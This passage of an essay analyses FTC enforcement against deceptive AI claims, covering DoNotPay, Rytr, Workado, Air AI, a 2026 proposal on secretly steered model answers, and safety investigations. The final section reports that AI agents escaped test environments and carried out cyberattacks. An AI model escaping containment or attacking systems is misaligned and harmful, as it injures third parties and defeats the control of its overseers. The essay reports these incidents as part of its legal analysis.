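A company that tests its software thoroughly on parking appeals but sells it as a lawyer may have excellent evidence, but only for a narrower claim than the one it makes. Drozdov and colleagues found large differences even between areas of law, with average pass rates of 44.2% on health law questions and 14.9% on family law. A customer could therefore infer very little from the software's success with parking tickets about how well it would handle a custody agreement.

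The company could advertise only the parking appeals, but even a high success rate might not show that the software works like a lawyer. If most drivers who appeal win anyway, a form letter would do as well. The company would need to know how lawyers do on similar tickets.

Another company might rely on benchmark scores from the supplier of its AI model. These could be part of its evidence, because the order does not require a company to run every test itself. However, they measure the model in the supplier's setup, not the whole product that customers buy. When Drozdov and colleagues took away Claude Opus 4.8's search tools and gave it a single attempt, its pass rate fell from 42.9% to 8.7%. A good score also wouldn't show whether the company's chatbot collects the facts the model needs, such as the date of the assault. The company would need to test the finished documents its own service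 produces from the sort of incomplete story that customers actually tell.

The hardest case is a tool whose documents experienced lawyers prefer to human ones in, say, 80 out of 100 matters, but which misses the filing deadline in five, while human lawyers miss it in one. The company could truthfully advertise the 80% result, provided the ad did not suggest that the tool was also reliable at meeting deadlines. Claiming that the tool "operates like a human lawyer" is different, because under the order that claim includes using legal expertise to avoid complications, and the FTC's complaint listed time limits among those complications.

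An average hides this problem because a late document counts as one bad grade among a hundred, although the client may have lost the whole claim. Lawyers miss deadlines too, so the standard can't be perfection. The company should compare how often the software and lawyers miss deadlines, and how serious the results are. If the software does worse, a warning in small print probably won't stop a "robot lawyer" headline from misleading customers. The company would do better to fix the deadline check, or to advertise only the drafting and tell customers prominently to confirm the deadline themselves.

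## Whether existing law is enough for false claims about AI

When the FTC announced the sweep, its chair, Lina Khan, said the cases made clear that "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books". The reasoning is that Section 5 bans deceptive claims about any product, including claims about what an AI tool can do. False or unsupported claims of this kind are therefore already illegal, and Congress does not need to pass an AI statute to ban them.

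In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026), who directed the agency's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, criticized a later FTC proposal on AI at length. But he agreed that ordinary deception analysis applies "without modification" when a company makes a specific, checkable claim about its AI without evidence. His examples were software that supposedly replaces a lawyer and a scanner that supposedly detects weapons.

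Whether existing law punishes such claims hard enough is a separate question. DoNotPay's payment was small and was not a fine. Someone could fully accept Khan's argument and still want a new statute that makes fines easier to impose.

The argument also doesn't cover harm that involves no false claim. Suppose DoNotPay had advertised its assault letter as half a page that software writes from one phrase, with no lawyer checking it and no guarantee that the customer still has time to sue. The letter would have been just as bad even though the ad was honest. Software can also harm people who never see an ad for it, such as a tenant whom a landlord's screening software wrongly rejects.

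Existing law does reach some of these cases. In April 2024 the FTC joined several other agencies in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), which said that their existing powers apply to automated systems as they do to other practices. Those powers include enforcing the laws against discrimination in jobs, housing and credit. Section 5's ban on unfair practices can also apply where a company has made no claim. Khan's line settles whether existing law is enough only for false advertising, and the question has to be argued separately for each other harm.

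### Ferguson's concurrence

Andrew Ferguson, then one of two Republican commissioners, voted for the DoNotPay case. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called it a great example of enforcing Section 5 against companies that deceive people about generative AI. He warned that businesses exploiting media hype and unfamiliarity with the technology "should expect a knock on the door".

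Ferguson also went further than the complaint on the facts. He called the service's legal advice "wholly inadequate" and thought that relying on its contracts and filings could be ruinous, while the complaint's main charge required only that DoNotPay lacked evidence for its claims.

In the rest of the statement, Ferguson distinguished the case from "the regulation of AI qua AI", meaning AI as such. He said the FTC was holding AI companies to the same standard of honesty that applies in every industry. Doing so might affect some AI-related activity, but Congress had given the FTC no power to regulate AI on its own, and he said the agency should resist "panicked calls" to become the country's comprehensive AI regulator.

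Ferguson also wrote that his vote did not endorse the State Bar of California's view that DoNotPay had practiced law without a license, since the FTC does not enforce state licensing laws. He doubted that aggressive enforcement of "lawyers' monopoly on legal services" would serve the public if a company built a system that gave accurate legal advice and drafted effective documents, or honestly advertised one that did less.

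This last point covers two different products. An accurate system is the easy case, because customers get what they need at a lower price. A weaker system that is honestly advertised is harder, because its customers know they are not getting a lawyer but may not know which question a lawyer would have asked. Licensing rules protect them from that kind of mistake, and advertising law mostly doesn't. But many of these customers would otherwise have no help, and a license requirement does nothing for someone who can't pay a licensed lawyer. Ferguson expressed a doubt about this tradeoff and did not try to resolve it.

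### The Rytr dispute

Khan and Ferguson agreed about DoNotPay but disagreed about Rytr. The FTC's main complaint against Rytr concerned the reviews its subscribers could generate, rather than any deception of those subscribers. Since April 2021, Rytr had offered "Testimonial & Review" as one of the uses of its AI writing assistant, and subscribers could generate as many reviews as they liked. The FTC alleged that the reviews contained specific details unrelated to what the user had typed, and that some subscribers had produced hundreds, and in some cases tens of thousands, of reviews.

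The majority concluded that Rytr was supplying the means to deceive, because its service could add details that the user never provided. A user might type only that a vacuum cleaner is great and get back a paragraph about how well it picks up cat hair. If the user has no cat and posts the review anyway, shoppers will read false evidence about the product. The majority also considered the service unfair, because a glut of fake reviews would hurt both shoppers and honest competitors.

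Ferguson dissented, and Melissa Holyoak, the other Republican, joined him. He objected that the tool had lawful uses, since an honest customer could generate a first draft and correct the details. He also argued that the complaint did not show that anyone had posted a false review written with Rytr. He feared that holding a toolmaker liable because a customer might commit fraud would threaten honest developers of a very general technology. Holyoak also wrote her own dissent, arguing that the majority had speculated about the injury and neglected the benefits.

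Both sides had a point. An account that generated tens of thousands of reviews is hard to explain as an honest customer writing first drafts, because nobody has tried that many products. But the order went well beyond such accounts by barring Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews, or promoted for that purpose, even to someone who wanted help describing a real purchase. A cap on volume might have dealt with the worst users without affecting the others. The ban probably had little effect on fake reviews anyway, since a general-purpose chatbot will write one on request.

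The FTC made the Rytr order final in December 2024, when Khan still had a majority. In July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan told the agency to review past orders that might unduly burden AI innovation. That December, with Ferguson as chair, the FTC reopened the case and set the order aside. It concluded that the order unduly burdened AI innovation and that the original complaint had not met the legal requirements for a violation. People who post fake reviews are still breaking the law, but the FTC no longer treats Rytr's sale of the tool as a violation.

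### False claims after 2024

Cases about companies' claims continued under Ferguson with little change. FBA Machine, one of the three store cases in the sweep, shows how little AI mattered in those cases. According to the FTC, Bratislav Rozenfeld started the business in 2021 as Passive Scaling and renamed it in 2023, after customers had demanded refunds and filed lawsuits. Under the new name, the business advertised "AI-powered" tools for pricing products. It also promised a "7-figure business", and its sales agents called the investment "risk-free". Under both names, the alleged deception was about earnings. The case ended in one of the 2025 orders against the store sellers.

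Workado's case is closer to DoNotPay's because the company was selling the AI itself. It advertised a detector as 98% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (2025) reports the FTC's allegation that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, where a coin toss would average 50%. In April 2025, the FTC proposed an order barring Workado from advertising the tool's accuracy without sufficient evidence, and the final order is dated August 21.

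This sort of case is much easier when the claim is numerical. Anyone with a set of labeled texts can test a detector, which is far simpler than testing a robot lawyer. But the qualification "general-purpose content" also matters, because a detector may do well on one kind of writing and fail on most others.

In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold "conversational AI" that would supposedly replace sales and customer service staff. The agency alleged that the company had also misled small businesses about its refund guarantee and about how much they could earn by reselling its services. The owners settled in 2026 and accepted a ban on marketing business opportunities. Air AI combined DoNotPay's claim that software can do a person's job with the earnings claims of the store cases.

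The agency was still bringing such cases in the summer of 2026. On August 27 the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over charges that they deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". This is the most basic kind of AI washing, because the firms allegedly did not offer the service they described.

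The FTC has kept the part of its 2024 approach that all five commissioners supported. It still sues over false and unsupported claims about AI, and still expects companies to have evidence before making a claim. It has dropped the theory that made Rytr answerable for what its customers might do with their reviews.

### The 2026 proposal on accuracy

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a much more ambitious use of the same law. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) addresses companies that deliberately steer a model's answers toward objectives its users don't expect. President Trump had ordered a statement on the subject in December 2025, and the FTC voted 2-0 to seek comments.

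The proposal starts from Khan's premise. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) notes that the FTC expressly stated that AI products are not exempt from Section 5. The new part is what the agency counts as a claim. As Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains, the FTC reasoned roughly as follows:

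1. AI companies market their systems as tools for solving problems, and so represent, at least implicitly, that the systems give the best answers reasonably achievable.
2. Consumers rely on this. One developer found that they accept answers without further fact-checking over 90% of the time.
3. A company that secretly trains a model to pursue some other objective, such as correcting what it sees as historical injustices, therefore misleads them.
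4. The motive makes no difference, even if the company is complying with a state law.

The theory covers deliberate design, so it does not apply to ordinary errors, or hallucinations. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing its other objectives clearly and persistently.

Most people would call it deceptive for a travel chatbot to secretly favor hotels that paid its owner, even if no ad had promised neutral advice. Sayyed agreed that a hidden and important difference between what a company represents and what its system is designed to do can deceive consumers.

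Sayyed objected that the FTC had assumed the representation was made instead of finding that it was. Many of the marketing lines the agency quoted, such as "Meet your thinking partner", look like puffery, whereas DoNotPay's slogan came with specific promises. Under its 1983 statement on deception, the FTC often needs outside evidence, such as surveys, before it reads an implied claim into an ad. Sayyed wrote that the 90% figure shows that people trust the answers but doesn't show what they believe about how companies train the models.

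He also complained that the FTC's examples were of left-wing steering, and that it exempted some safety refusals and cybersecurity limits without explaining why consumers would expect them. He pointed out that the claim that companies are secretly distorting facts rested on a single news report about one employee's remarks. He suggested that an agency that requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their claims should hold itself to a similar standard.

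In Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller attacked the proposal more broadly. He argued that it identified no false advertisement or deceived consumer, and that shaping a chatbot's answers is editing, which the First Amendment protects. He recalled that in 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so would have meant judging the news itself. His constitutional argument is less settled than he made it sound. Sayyed, who shared the concern, noted that the Supreme Court has not decided whether training a model counts as protected editorial judgment.

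The FTC argued that federal law overrides a state law to the extent that the state law forces companies to deceive consumers. Its example was Colorado's AI law, which can make AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes. Sayyed convincingly answers that a company could follow the Colorado law and tell its users so, which by the FTC's own account would prevent the deception. A policy statement is also not binding law, so it cannot override a state statute by itself.

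DoNotPay gives the FTC's proposed policy statement little support. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) cites the case as an example of the earlier approach, which focused on claims about what AI can do. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026), the FTC's only example of actual enforcement concerned misleading claims that a conversational AI tool could replace humans. That description fits Air AI, an ordinary case about claims of what a product can do. Comments on the proposal closed on July 31, 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

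The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Ferguson's 2024 concurrence, in which he said the FTC could reach AI only incidentally, while enforcing rules that apply to everyone. If nearly every AI company implicitly promises the best possible answer, almost any undisclosed choice about training could be grounds for a deception case, and the agency would be supervising how companies build their models.

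### Safety incidents

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential safety risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported incidents in which their AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

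Two weeks later the agency sent the two companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena it can use before deciding whether to sue. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cites an unnamed source who said each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC asked for marketing materials as well as documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The source also said the FTC planned to make top executives testify. By then Ferguson was co-chairing a federal task force on AI, and Curi reports that he had echoed the view that companies should not release unsafe AI systems.

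The request for marketing materials suggests one fairly conventional case. If a company advertised safeguards that it did not have or had never properly tested, the FTC could apply the reasoning it used against DoNotPay's claims about its legal service. A group of state attorneys general is already trying a similar approach in a suit against OpenAI, filed under consumer protection laws on the day the demands went out. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled users, including children, about how safe its chatbot was.

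That reasoning would not help someone whose website an escaped agent had attacked, because the victim may never have bought anything from the company or read its ads. The FTC would probably have to argue unfairness instead. The victim could hardly have avoided the attack, but the FTC would also need to show substantial injury to consumers and weigh it against any benefits of the practice that caused it. A general duty to prove that a model is safe before releasing it would go further, and Ferguson said in 2024 that Congress had not given the FTC the power to regulate AI in that way.
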